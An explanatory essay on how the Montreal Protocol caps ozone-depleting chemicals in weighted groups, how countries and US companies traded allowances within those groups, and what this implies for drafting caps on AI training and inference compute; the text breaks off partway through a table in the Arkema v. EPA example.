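# Trading within weighted groups, from the Montreal Protocol to caps on AI compute

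## What does the Montreal Protocol add up, and what can be swapped for what?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals each member country may make and use. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and halons, used mostly in fire extinguishers. Both drift up to the ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage plants. The treaty dates from 16 September 1987 and entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to the British government's printed text (FCDO, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990).

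The Protocol mostly sorts chemicals into groups and limits a weighted total for each group, rather than limiting each chemical separately. A country may therefore make more of one CFC if it makes less of another, but it may not offset extra halons by making fewer CFCs. Anyone drafting a limit on the computing power used for artificial intelligence must likewise decide which uses of computers share a limit, and how much one use must shrink for another to grow.

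### From tonnes to calculated levels

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the treaty article by article, and the arithmetic is in UNEP's *Article 3*. Each Party (the treaty's word for a member country) starts from the tonnes of each listed chemical that it produced in the year. It multiplies each figure by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, or ODP, and adds the results within each group. The sum is its calculated level of production for that group. It then does the same for imports and for exports. Its calculated level of consumption is production plus imports minus exports. In symbols, for a group $g$ of chemicals $i$ with weights $w_i$:

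$$P_g = \sum_{i \in g} w_i\, p_i \qquad\qquad C_g = P_g + M_g - X_g$$

Here $p_i$ is the tonnage of chemical $i$ produced, and $M_g$ and $X_g$ are the group's imports and exports, weighted and summed in the same way.

Each gas is weighted by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Regulations 1996* define this as the steady-state loss of ozone per unit mass of the gas emitted, relative to the loss from the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1, and a gas with an ODP of 10 destroys ten times as much ozone per kilogram. Parties report in ODP-tonnes, which are tonnes multiplied by ODP.

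The total depends a good deal on what the Protocol counts before any weighting. Under the definitions in the NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a consolidated text with the later amendments, production excludes whatever a Party destroys by an approved technology and whatever its factories use up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count as new production. The CFC inside a finished refrigerator is not a "controlled substance", so a country can import refrigerators without adding to its calculated consumption. "Consumption" is an accounting figure more than a measure of use, so a drum of CFC-12 that sits in a warehouse all year counts in full. Since 1993 Parties have also been unable to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so a tonne sold to one of those countries counts toward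 the seller's own consumption.

Annex A, the treaty's original list, has two groups. The weights below come from UNEP's *Annex A*, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Group | Chemical | ODP | Room made by cutting 10 kt of CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 | – |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10 kt |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 | 12.5 kt |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 | 10 kt |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 | 16.7 kt |
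| II | halon-1211 | 3.0 | none |
| II | halon-1301 | 10.0 | none |
| II | halon-2402 | 6.0 | none |

Suppose a Party makes 100 kilotonnes (kt) of CFC-11 and 50 kt of CFC-113 in a year. Its calculated level of production for Group I is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140. If 140 is also its limit, the Party can cut CFC-11 by 10 kt, which frees 10 weighted units, and use them to make 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 kt more CFC-113. It then produces 2.5 kt more chemical in total, while its calculated level stays at 140.

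The freedom to swap matters more once the limit starts to fall. The 1987 wording, in UNEP's *Article 2*, required Parties to bring CFCs down to 80 per cent of their 1986 level from July 1993. A Party that started at 140 would have to reach 112. It could cut only CFC-11, to 72 kt, or only CFC-113, to 15 kt, or make smaller cuts to both. All of these options comply, so the Party can cut whichever uses are cheapest to give up.

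Suppose the same Party also makes 2 kt of halon-1301. Halon-1301 has an ODP of 10, so each kilotonne counts as much as 10 kt of CFC-11, and the 2 kt count as 20. The Party's level is then 140 in Group I, which includes CFC-11, and 20 in Group II, which includes halon-1301. If a single limit covered everything, the Party could make 10 kt less CFC-11 and 1 kt more halon-1301, and its total would stay at 160. The Protocol does not allow this because it limits each group separately.

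Separating CFCs from halons also let negotiators set different timetables for the two groups. In 1987 they agreed to freeze CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and then cut them in two rounds, but they agreed only to freeze halons, starting in 1992. Later meetings tightened both timetables. In the consolidated text, the CFC limit is 25 per cent of the 1986 level from 1994 and zero from 1996, while the halon limit drops straight to zero in 1994 (with exceptions for essential uses and for the basic needs of developing countries). A limit of zero leaves nothing to swap, so the CFC example is now mostly historical.

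A basket is a set of things counted together under one cap, such as a Montreal group of chemicals. Things are fungible when less of one makes room for more of another at the ratio of their weights. They must share a cap, not just have weights. CFC-13 has the same ODP as CFC-11, 1.0, but the annexes in *The Montreal Protocol*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, place it in a different group (Annex B, Group I), so cutting a tonne of one does not allow an extra tonne of the other. Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and methyl bromide each have a group to themselves, so each sum has only one term and the weight makes almost no difference.

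A footnote to Annex A describes the weights as estimates, open to periodic revision. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 2*, allows the Parties to change them by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. The decision then binds every Party, including those that voted against it. The 1986 baseline is also calculated using the weights, so a new weight would presumably change a Party's limit as well as its current total. For some less-studied chemicals, the annexes give only a range, such as 0.02 to 0.06 for HCFC-133, and the Protocol uses the highest value.

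Each weight also measures only one harm. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same ODP, but the annexes list a global warming potential of 4,750 for CFC-11 and 10,900 for CFC-12. A Party that replaces a tonne of CFC-11 with a tonne of CFC-12 keeps the same ozone total but more than doubles the warming effect of that tonne. The Parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty in 2016 because of their effect on the climate, and these are weighted by global warming potential. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, so giving up a tonne of HFC-134a (1,430) makes room for about 2.1 tonnes of HFC-32 (675).

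### Exchange between substances, producers and countries

In the examples so far, one country changes the mix of substances it produces. The treaty requires no permission for this exchange between substances, since it follows from the sum in Article 3.

Exchange between producers is mostly a domestic matter, because the Protocol binds Parties and does not assign quantities to companies. A government that divides its national total among manufacturers and importers may let them sell their shares to one another, as several did. When they trade, one firm's output rises and another's falls, but the national total stays the same.

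Exchange between countries does need a treaty rule, which is Article 2(5). It lets a Party transfer any portion of its calculated level of production to another Party for one or more control periods (normally calendar years), provided that their combined production in each group stays within their combined limit for that group. Each Party must notify the treaty's Secretariat of the terms and period by the time of the transfer. Because the condition applies to each group separately, one country's spare CFC allowance still cannot cover another's excess of halons.

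The 1987 version was much narrower. It applied only to the CFC limits, and at least one Party to the deal had to have had 1986 production of Group I chemicals under 25 kilotonnes. The deal also had to be for "industrial rationalization", which the treaty defines as moving production between Parties for economic efficiency or to cover shortfalls expected from plant closures. For example, a small producer could close its one ageing plant and let a neighbour make the chemical instead. The present text has neither the size test nor the purpose requirement.

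A case from 2004 shows how the rule works. Greece reported producing 2,793 ODP-tonnes of CFCs, all to meet the basic domestic needs of developing countries, against a limit of 1,168. It explained that the United Kingdom had transferred 1,786 ODP-tonnes of production rights to it that year, raising its limit to 2,954. In UNEP's *Decision XVIII/25*, the Parties accepted these figures but still found Greece in non-compliance because it had not notified the Secretariat before the transfer. Without timely notice, nobody else can tell whether a country producing above its original limit has received a transfer or breached the treaty.

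The two countries traded in ODP-tonnes, a weighted unit that is not tied to a particular chemical. For every tonne of CFC-12 rights Britain gave up, Greece could produce 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. Within a group, countries can therefore freely combine transfers to each other with swaps between substances.

Consumption is harder to transfer than production. Article 2 lets countries transfer it only for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. Both countries must be developed, and the one giving up its share must have consumed no more than 0.25 kg of CFCs per head in 1989. Members of a regional economic organisation, such as the European Union, may also agree to meet their consumption limits jointly.

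### The same arithmetic for computation

"Compute" means the processing power used to train or run AI models. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure how much work a computer has done, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure how fast it works. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a modelling paper on national competition in AI, treats the two as a stock and a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can set its threshold in either unit. A limit on speed restricts how much computing a facility could do, whatever it uses the computing for. For example, a data centre held to 10^18 FLOP/s cannot exceed about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

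AI compute falls into two main kinds. Training compute is the operations that set or change a model's parameters, the numbers (often trillions of them) that determine how it behaves. It includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large run. Inference compute is the operations that run a finished model on a task. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that extra inference also improves results, since a system can generate many candidate answers and keep the best, or work through intermediate steps before it replies. Either kind can be domain-specific, meaning that it trains or runs models built for a single field, such as models of protein or DNA sequences.

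Training and inference are both measured in FLOP, so they are easy to add. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the standard approximation for today's language models: a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2ND$ FLOP to process $D$ tokens (word fragments) and about $6ND$ FLOP to train on them. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap that pooled training with inference, a developer who gave up that run could instead process 30 trillion tokens with an existing model of the same size. This ratio of three inference tokens to one training token follows from the arithmetic, as does the swap of 12.5 kt of CFC-113 for 10 kt of CFC-11.

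A FLOP is much more like a tonne than an ODP-tonne, though, because it measures how much computation is done, not how much harm it causes. A cap that adds up FLOP gives every operation a weight of 1, whether it is used to train a frontier model or to answer a question about train times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that it would be preferable to limit training by what the finished system can do, but it uses FLOP because nobody can confidently predict that before training. Chemists, by contrast, could calculate how much ozone a kilogram of halon-1301 destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11.

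A limit on AI can be an annual budget for a country or company, as in the Protocol, or a ceiling on the size of any single training run or system, which the Protocol hardly uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes mechanisms to prevent training runs above a critical size, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as 10^25 FLOP. Under such a ceiling alone, a company could carry out twenty separate runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.8 × 10^26 in all, without breaking a rule. Cancelling one run would not raise the limit on any other. An annual budget of 10^26 FLOP would stop the company after eleven of these runs, but it could use any FLOP saved on one run for the next.

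The laws governments have written are looser than either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's AI Act, a US executive order since revoked and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that all three count training compute and attach no duty to inference. The EU figure of 10^25 FLOP triggers extra obligations, and a developer that accepts them may exceed it. International proposals go further, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical means, places them at a conceptual or early negotiating stage.

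An annual budget for AI would have to specify which kinds of compute can be exchanged for each other, as Annex A did for CFCs and halons. Its drafters could put training, inference and domain-specific compute in one group, so that a FLOP saved on one could be used for another. Or they could cap each separately, as the Protocol does with its groups, which would prohibit some harmless exchanges along with the dangerous ones. Which option protects better depends on how far a FLOP of one kind can replace a FLOP of another, both in useful work and in harm.

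## Why are CFCs and halons in separate groups?

In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs but only to freeze halons. A single weighted total has only one limit, so the treaty needed two totals. It is less clear why governments set a looser limit for halons. The reasons given in the negotiating papers differ from those a participant later recalled.

### Which chemicals to cover

The talks opened in Geneva in December 1986, and UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) gives their purpose as a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons. At the second session, in Vienna the following February, everyone agreed to cover CFC-11 and CFC-12 but disagreed about what else to include. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session, Japan wanted immediate controls on those two chemicals, with others to follow after a scientific review. Argentina preferred to cover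 only the fully halogenated CFCs, in which chlorine and fluorine have replaced every hydrogen atom, so the molecule survives long enough to reach the ozone layer. Several delegates thought a short list would attract more signatures. One presented figures to show that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not be enough, even if both were eventually cut by 95 per cent.

The delegates had an estimate of each chemical's share of ozone depletion, calculated by multiplying the tonnes produced by the chemical's depletion weight. CFC-12 accounted for 33.6 per cent, CFC-11 for 31.6, CFC-113 for 10.1, halon-1211 and halon-1301 for 8.4 each, and the solvent methyl chloroform for 6.7. A treaty covering only CFC-12 and CFC-11 would have left out about a third of the estimated depletion.

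To keep the list open, Canada proposed sorting chemicals into three schedules: those for immediate control, those whose effect needed measuring, and those under review. A chemical under review would move to the second schedule once its manufacture and use passed 0.5 per cent of the global emission limit, or about 5 kilotonnes. At 2 per cent, or about 20 kilotonnes, it would come under control. Many delegates liked the idea, but the final treaty left the Parties to decide on each addition.

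At the third session, in Geneva in April 1987, the two largest negotiating parties were far apart. The United States wanted a pooled cap on CFCs and halons. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) describes its proposal as a freeze on all fully halogenated substances, halons included, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to deplete ozone, followed by step-by-step cuts until only uses without a commercial substitute remained. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, proposed a freeze and then a 20 per cent cut, and its representative cautioned that the offer covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

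### Why five CFCs share one cap

The scientists at the April session wrote that the protocol would not protect ozone if it let users replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with CFC-114 or CFC-115, which also had high weights and long lifetimes. They recommended that the protocol consider all long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group. Halons are also fully halogenated, so the advice, taken literally, fits the American single total better than the two groups that governments eventually adopted.

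This argument supports wide coverage more than pooling. Five separate caps, one for each CFC, would also have stopped users from avoiding controls by switching to CFC-114. A combined cap adds flexibility, and governments had settled on one by the end of April. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the session that delegations now generally agreed to freeze CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113. He described the decision to count substances in combination as a major advance. CFC-114 and CFC-115 stayed in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not yet agreed on.

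A later explanation, associated with Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, is that the combined cap eased Japan's concern over CFC-113. Electronics makers used this solvent to clean semiconductor chips, and substitutes looked hard to find. The explanation makes economic sense. For example, a country that uses 40 kt of CFC-12, largely in aerosol cans, and 20 kt of CFC-113 has a weighted total of 56, which a 20 per cent cut reduces to 44.8. Under a combined cap, it can keep all 20 kt of the solvent and reduce CFC-12 to 28.8 kt. Under separate caps, it would have to cut the solvent to 16 kt.

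The claim about Japan's motive is plausible, but the contemporary evidence for it is thin. In the plenary records of February and April, Japan asks to begin with CFC-11 and CFC-12, and wants the treaty to take account of whether alternatives exist. Neither record attributes a remark about CFC-113 to Japan.

### How halons left the common total

The scientists' April table puts 1985 production of halon-1211 and halon-1301 at about 10 kt each. Together they made up little more than 1 per cent of the tonnage of all the chemicals in the table, but about 12 per cent of the total when each tonne is weighted by its effect on ozone.

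Delegates gave a legal and a scientific reason for hesitating over halons. In April, a delegate warned that UNEP's Governing Council had authorised talks only on fully halogenated CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask the Council for a wider mandate. On the science, the working group called its halon weights provisional and noted that they depend on how much chlorine is already in the stratosphere, since each kilogram of halon destroys more ozone when more chlorine is present. A fixed exchange rate between halons and CFCs would therefore have become less accurate as chlorine from CFCs built up. The scientists did not argue that halons needed a separate cap, though this point would support one.

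The single total was still in place in July, when legal drafters meeting in The Hague prepared UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987). Article 3 requires each Party to add all the controlled substances into one weighted total. The annex lists CFCs and halons separately, but the total combines them. The halons are in square brackets, as is a separate paragraph that would freeze them within three years of the treaty's entry into force, two years later than the CFCs. The words "and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances" in the title are also bracketed. A footnote gives the alternative of leaving halons to a conference resolution, on the grounds that governments needed more data on their use, emission rates and ozone-depleting potential.

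Two months later, the signed treaty required Parties to add up the results "for each such group". The change therefore came between 15 July and 16 September 1987, and neither text explains it. The final annex also included a third halon, halon-2402, with its weight listed as "to be determined". Parties could not have calculated a pooled total until halon-2402 had a weight. Separate groups let them calculate the CFC total without it, although this may have been more a convenience than the reason for the separation.

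The signed treaty, in the text that the *Official Journal of the European Communities* (1988) printed, sets these limits on consumption in developed countries, as percentages of the 1986 level:

| From | Group I: CFCs | Group II: halons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100 | no limit |
| 1 January 1992 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 July 1993 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 July 1998 | 50 | 100 |

Production had the same limits, but a Party could exceed them by 10 per cent of its 1986 level, or 15 per cent in the last CFC stage, to supply developing countries or to let another country close a plant. The final CFC cut would apply unless two-thirds of the Parties voting, with at least two-thirds of the Parties' CFC consumption, decided otherwise. Halons had no scheduled cut. Six weeks after the signing, a British minister told Parliament that countries would halve CFC consumption by the end of the century and hold halons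 at 1986 levels (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 October 1987 vol 121 c273W*, 1987).

Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the control article for the United States, later gave a more political account of the halons in an oral history from ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. He says that the Soviet Union wanted to keep halons for fire extinguishers in its military aircraft, and that the United States also wanted to protect military uses. He adds that many negotiators pushed to include halons because they were so destructive, but that how fast anyone could give them up depended on finding alternatives.

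Reinstein was at the negotiations, and military need would explain why the treaty froze halons without cutting them. But he was speaking long afterwards, and he dates the 50 per cent CFC cut to 1992, though the treaty set it for 1998. His account also explains the weak obligation on halons better than it explains why they were totalled separately from CFCs. The weak obligation may simply have required a separate total.

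These documents contain no argument that trading CFCs for halons would itself be dangerous. A single total might have been stricter. On the April figures, the world produced about 908 weighted kt of CFCs and 130 of halons in 1985. Halving the combined total of 1,038 kt would leave 519 kt, while halving only the CFCs and freezing the halons leaves 454 + 130 = 584 kt, about an eighth more. But a single total would have let producers make more halons by cutting CFCs, at an exchange rate that the scientists did not yet trust.

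The separate groups for CFCs and halons reflect how far governments were willing to cut each. The Montreal Protocol is therefore weak evidence that separate caps protect better than a pooled one. Someone who wanted to cap training compute and inference compute separately would need a better reason than this precedent.

### From two groups to eleven

The Parties soon began to add chemicals. UNEP's *Final Report* on an early round of talks about revising the treaty contains proposals to control all other CFCs with a weight above 0.1 and to halve halons by 1995. It also covers methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. The Parties put these two solvents and the remaining CFCs in Annex B, and later added further annexes.

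The table covers developed countries and follows the NUS Centre for International Law's text of the treaty. The weight for ozone-depleting chemicals is their ODP, or the highest value where the treaty gives a range. The weight for HFCs is their global warming potential (GWP), the warming a kilogram of the gas causes relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

| Group | Chemicals | Weight | First limit | Final limit | Swaps between substances? |
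|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-I | 5 CFCs | 0.6–1.0 | 1989 | zero, 1996 | yes, until 1996 |
| A-II | 3 halons | 3–10 | 1992 | zero, 1994 | yes, until 1994 |
| B-I | 10 other CFCs | 1.0 | 1993 | zero, 1996 | yes, until 1996 |
| B-II | carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1995 | zero, 1996 | no |
| B-III | methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 1993 | zero, 1996 | no |
| C-I | hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 0.005–0.52 | 1996 | zero, 2020 | yes, until 2020 |
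| C-II | hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) | 0.1–7.5 | 1996 | zero, 1996 | no, zero from the start |
| C-III | bromochloromethane | 0.12 | 2002 | zero, 2002 | no |
| E-I | methyl bromide | 0.6 | 1995 | zero, 2005 | no |
| F-I | 17 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 53–9,810 | 2019 | 15% of baseline, 2036 | yes |
| F-II | HFC-23 | 14,800 | 2019 | 15% of baseline, 2036 | see below |

The zero limits have exceptions for essential or critical uses. HCFC users are also allowed 0.5 per cent of their baseline until 2030, mainly to service old equipment.

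When a group contains only one substance, as with carbon tetrachloride or methyl bromide, countries can't swap it for another substance, but they can still transfer production limits to each other. The world made about 550 kt of the solvent methyl chloroform in 1985. If it had shared a cap with the first five CFCs, halving its production would have made room for 27.5 kt of CFC-11.

The ten CFCs in Annex B have a weight of 1.0, the same as CFC-11, so chemistry alone does not explain why they are in a separate group. They were added by an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and their limits use a 1989 baseline instead of a 1986 one. If they had been added to the original CFC total, countries would have had to calculate different sums depending on which amendments they had accepted. This group too may have been kept separate for legal convenience.

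HFC-23 has its own group in Annex F, even though it appears to share a limit with the other HFCs. Article 3 calculates totals group by group, but Article 2J sets its limit for "the controlled substances in Annex F", which on its face covers both groups. The separate group lets the treaty require the destruction of HFC-23 without extending that duty to every HFC. From 2020, a Party that manufactures HCFCs or HFCs must use an approved technology to destroy the HFC-23 that its factories generate, as far as practicable.

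### Limits calculated from another group's past

Some limits depend partly on what a country once used from a different group. The HCFC limit is the clearest example. A developed country's baseline is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 consumption of the original five CFCs, both weighted by ODP:

$$B_{\text{HCFC}} = H_{1989} + 0.028\,C_{1989}$$

Because HCFCs have low weights, this small percentage allowed a large tonnage. A country that used 100 kt of CFC-12 in 1989 got 2.8 weighted kt from this term. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has an ODP of 0.055, so the country could use 2.8 ÷ 0.055 = 51 kt of it, enough to replace about half of its old CFC tonnage.

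The HFC baseline borrows from HCFCs in the same way. Most developed countries take their average HFC consumption for 2011 to 2013 and add 15 per cent of their HCFC baseline, with everything weighted by GWP:

$$B_{\text{HFC}} = \overline{F}_{2011\text{–}2013} + 0.15\,B_{\text{HCFC}}$$

The Parties may allow a developed country to add 25 per cent instead and make smaller early cuts. Developing countries add 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, which is their average for 2009 and 2010, to their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 or, for some, 2024 to 2026. The Parties agreed this rule in 2016, before either HFC period began, so a country that used more HFCs during its period would get a higher limit afterwards.

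A developed country's HCFC baseline includes 2.8 per cent of its old CFC use, so its HFC baseline includes 0.15 × 2.8 = 0.42 per cent of that use. For the country with 100 kt of CFC-12 in 1989, this alone would allow about 3.2 kt of HFC-134a before the scheduled cuts.

These borrowed percentages work more like a starting allowance for countries whose users were moving from one family of chemicals to the next than like a way to trade between groups. The 1989 figures are fixed, so a country that cuts another tonne of CFCs today gains no extra allowance for HCFCs or HFCs.

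The rule for developing countries seems to combine the groups more directly. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years if their consumption of "the controlled substances" stayed below 0.3 kg per person, without mentioning groups. If that means one total for all of Annex A, as the wording suggests, a kilogram of halon-1301 used up as much of the allowance as ten kilograms of CFC-11.

### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

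Negotiators knew early on which chemicals CFC users would switch to. The scientists' April 1987 table had a class for partly halogenated chemicals already on sale, including CFC-22 (now called HCFC-22), with production of 210 kt. Another class held possible CFC replacements not yet made in commercial quantities, such as HFC-134a, which has an ODP of zero. The scientists thought that such low-weight chemicals had significant value as substitutes, so they kept them separate from the long-lived chemicals they wanted regulated.

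HCFCs contain hydrogen, which lets most of the gas break down before it reaches the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine, so they do not destroy ozone in the same way. Reinstein recalls that DuPont and other chemical companies were developing both families as the main substitutes for CFCs. Among the older refrigerants, ammonia is toxic, and propane and butane catch fire easily. With HCFCs and HFCs, users of refrigerators, air conditioners and foams could give up CFCs and keep the same kind of equipment.

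Replacing a tonne of CFC-12 with a tonne of HCFC-22 cuts its weighted effect on the ozone layer by about 95 per cent, and replacing the HCFC-22 with HFC-134a removes the rest. But use of a chemical outside every cap can grow without limit, and even a chemical with a small weight can have a large total effect if enough of it is used. In 1992 the Parties agreed to cap HCFCs from 1996, the same year CFCs had to reach zero in developed countries. Under the treaty, Parties should also try to limit HCFCs to uses that controlled substances already served and that have no better alternative.

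The move to HFCs exposed another gap. An ODP-weighted cap could not restrain HFC-134a, because every tonne added zero to the total. But HFCs do warm the climate. Per kilogram, HFC-134a warms it 1,430 times as much as carbon dioxide, which is less than HCFC-22 (1,810), but HFC-125 (3,500) and HFC-143a (4,470) warm it more than either. The HFC limits that the Parties agreed in 2016 began in 2019 for most developed countries, a year before HCFCs were due to reach zero there.

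Canada's schedules would probably have caught a fast-growing HCFC sooner, but they too were based only on damage to ozone. The scientists had come closer to addressing the later problem in April 1987, when they asked UNEP to work out how much each CFC and its possible replacements would warm the climate, so that governments could judge which substitutes were acceptable.

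## How has swapping within a group worked in practice?

The Montreal Protocol binds countries, so each government had to divide its national total among companies and decide how much of the treaty's freedom to swap chemicals to give them. The United States gave companies nearly all of that freedom for CFCs and halons. For HCFCs, the government itself chose which chemicals to cut first, and it ended up in court over what a company that swaps one HCFC for another may claim in later years. Its HFC allowances avoid that dispute because they are not tied to a particular chemical.

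### Company allowances for CFCs and halons

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave producers and importers allowances based on their 1986 market shares. Mullins (1997), in *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading*, counted five CFC producers, three halon producers, 14 CFC importers and six halon importers. The allowances were free to the companies but valuable because supply was limited. Congress later taxed the chemicals, partly to recover this windfall, according to Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*.

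Other governments divided their totals differently. The European Commission gave producers quotas based on past output, which they could trade within the European Union or with companies in other treaty countries. Singapore auctioned half of its allowances and allocated the rest. New Zealand, which made none of these chemicals, issued tradable import permits. Mullins cites anecdotal evidence that trades there were rare.

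From 1990 the US had separate allowances for each CFC and halon, so an allowance for CFC-12 did not let its holder make CFC-113. The holder had to convert it first. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) let a company convert only to another chemical in the same group. To convert a quantity $q_1$ of a chemical with weight $w_1$, the company gave up $1.01\,q_1$ and received

$$q_2 = q_1 \times \frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

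of a chemical with weight $w_2$. A company converting 100,000 kg of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) to CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) therefore lost 101,000 kg of CFC-12 allowances and gained 125,000 kg of CFC-113. The extra 1,000 kg disappeared from the national total.

This offset exists because of a rule Congress set in section 607 of the Clean Air Act (*Exchange authority* in the U.S. Code), which requires trades to produce greater total reductions each year than would happen without them. An even swap would break that rule, so EPA took 1 per cent of each trade.

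EPA checked a company's balance when it asked to convert allowances, and the company could go ahead if EPA did not reply within three working days. From 1995 companies could also convert allowances during the 45 days after a year ended, so a company that had made too much CFC-113 by December could still cover the excess with leftover CFC-12 allowances.

EPA's figures, which Mullins reproduces, show how many allowances for CFCs, halons and similar chemicals US companies traded with one another:

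| Year | Trades | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 4 | 1,152 |
| 1990 | 15 | 1,017 |
| 1991 | 48 | 80,707 |
| 1992 | 171 | 73,355 |
| 1993 | 123 | 67,264 |
| 1994 | 138 | 56,657 |
| 1995 | 62 | 40,933 |
| Total | 561 | 321,085 |

Companies clearly used the market, but these figures are a poor measure of swaps between chemicals. If one company sold CFC-12 allowances to another that also made CFC-12, the sale would appear in the table even though no chemicals were swapped. A company that converted its own allowances from one chemical to another made no trade, so its conversion would presumably not appear.

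One per cent of everything in the table is about 3,200 tonnes over seven years. That is a rough upper limit on what the offset achieved on these trades, so the offset added little protection.

Mullins writes that pooling let countries move fastest on phasing out the chemicals that were easiest to replace. This is to be expected, but the paper gives no figures for individual chemicals to support it. There is also little evidence of how much money pooling saved. EPA considered the programme relatively successful and industry welcomed it, but NOAA Fisheries (1995) reported that no detailed estimates of the savings were available.

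Hammitt reports that EPA estimated regulating each use of the chemicals directly would take 32 staff and cost companies $300 million a year in paperwork, compared with four staff and $2.4 million for tradable permits. These are the best-known cost figures, and they are a good argument for capping a few producers instead of policing thousands of users. They are a weak argument for swapping between chemicals, because separate caps on each CFC would also have applied to those few producers.

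Companies had less freedom to move allowances between years. Hammitt says they could save permits for later, while Mullins says they could not save unused quota, only stockpile chemicals they had already made. Mullins's account fits the regulations better, since they tie each allowance to a particular year. A company that expected a shortage had to make the chemical early and store it.

### Removing the most damaging HCFCs first

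The treaty puts all HCFCs in one group. The US consumption limit for that group was 15,240 ODP-tonnes from 1996, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013), falling to 65 per cent of that level in 2004 and 25 per cent in 2010. The country could meet these limits with any mix of HCFCs. The treaty's weights are 0.11 for HCFC-141b, 0.065 for HCFC-142b and 0.055 for HCFC-22. Under the treaty alone, giving up two tonnes of HCFC-22 would have made room for one more tonne of HCFC-141b, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam.

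In 1992 environmental and industry groups petitioned EPA to eliminate the most damaging HCFCs first. EPA agreed, and the following year it decided to eliminate HCFC-141b first, then greatly restrict HCFC-142b and HCFC-22, with the rest to follow. In 2003 it cut HCFC-141b allowances to zero, apart from small amounts that companies could request. Until the end of 2009, it left allowances for the other two at 100 per cent of each company's baseline, which was the company's highest year between 1994 and 1997. Eliminating HCFC-141b was enough to keep the country under its 2004 limit without cutting the other two.

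The United States used the treaty's flexibility to keep HCFC-22 at full volume by giving up HCFC-141b. But EPA chose that swap for the whole country. A foam manufacturer could not get more HCFC-141b by buying HCFC-22 allowances and converting them. Companies could convert allowances only between the HCFCs that EPA still allowed, with a smaller offset of 0.1 per cent.

This arrangement required EPA to forecast demand for individual chemicals. For 2010 it estimated how much HCFC-22 the country would need, mainly to service existing air conditioners and refrigerators, and issued allowances for 80 per cent of that amount. Recycled gas was supposed to cover the rest. By 2013 EPA had concluded that it had overestimated the need for new HCFC-22, and issued fewer consumption allowances. If each allowance had covered any HCFC by weight, EPA would have needed to set only the total, and companies would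 have chosen the mix. They might also have kept HCFC-141b in production for years longer, which the petitioners wanted to prevent.

### A swap for one year, or for good?

Early in 2008, two chemical companies, Arkema and Solvay, asked EPA to convert HCFC-142b allowances into HCFC-22 allowances. On EPA's form, they could choose to transfer either current-year or baseline allowances. Both companies ticked "baseline", and EPA did not object.

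The difference matters because EPA calculates each year's allowances as a percentage of the baseline. A company with a baseline of 100,000 kg of HCFC-22 got allowances for 17,700 kg in 2012, when the percentage was 17.7. If the swaps changed the two companies' baselines permanently, they would affect the companies' allowances for as long as EPA kept using those baselines.

The two chemicals also had very different futures. The D.C. Circuit's *Arkema Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, gives the percentages that EPA had set for 2014. Applied to a company with 100,000 kg of HCFC-142b baseline, and leaving out the small offset, they work out as follows:

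| | Keeps HCFC-142b | Swaps to HCFC-22 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 kg | 118,182 kg |
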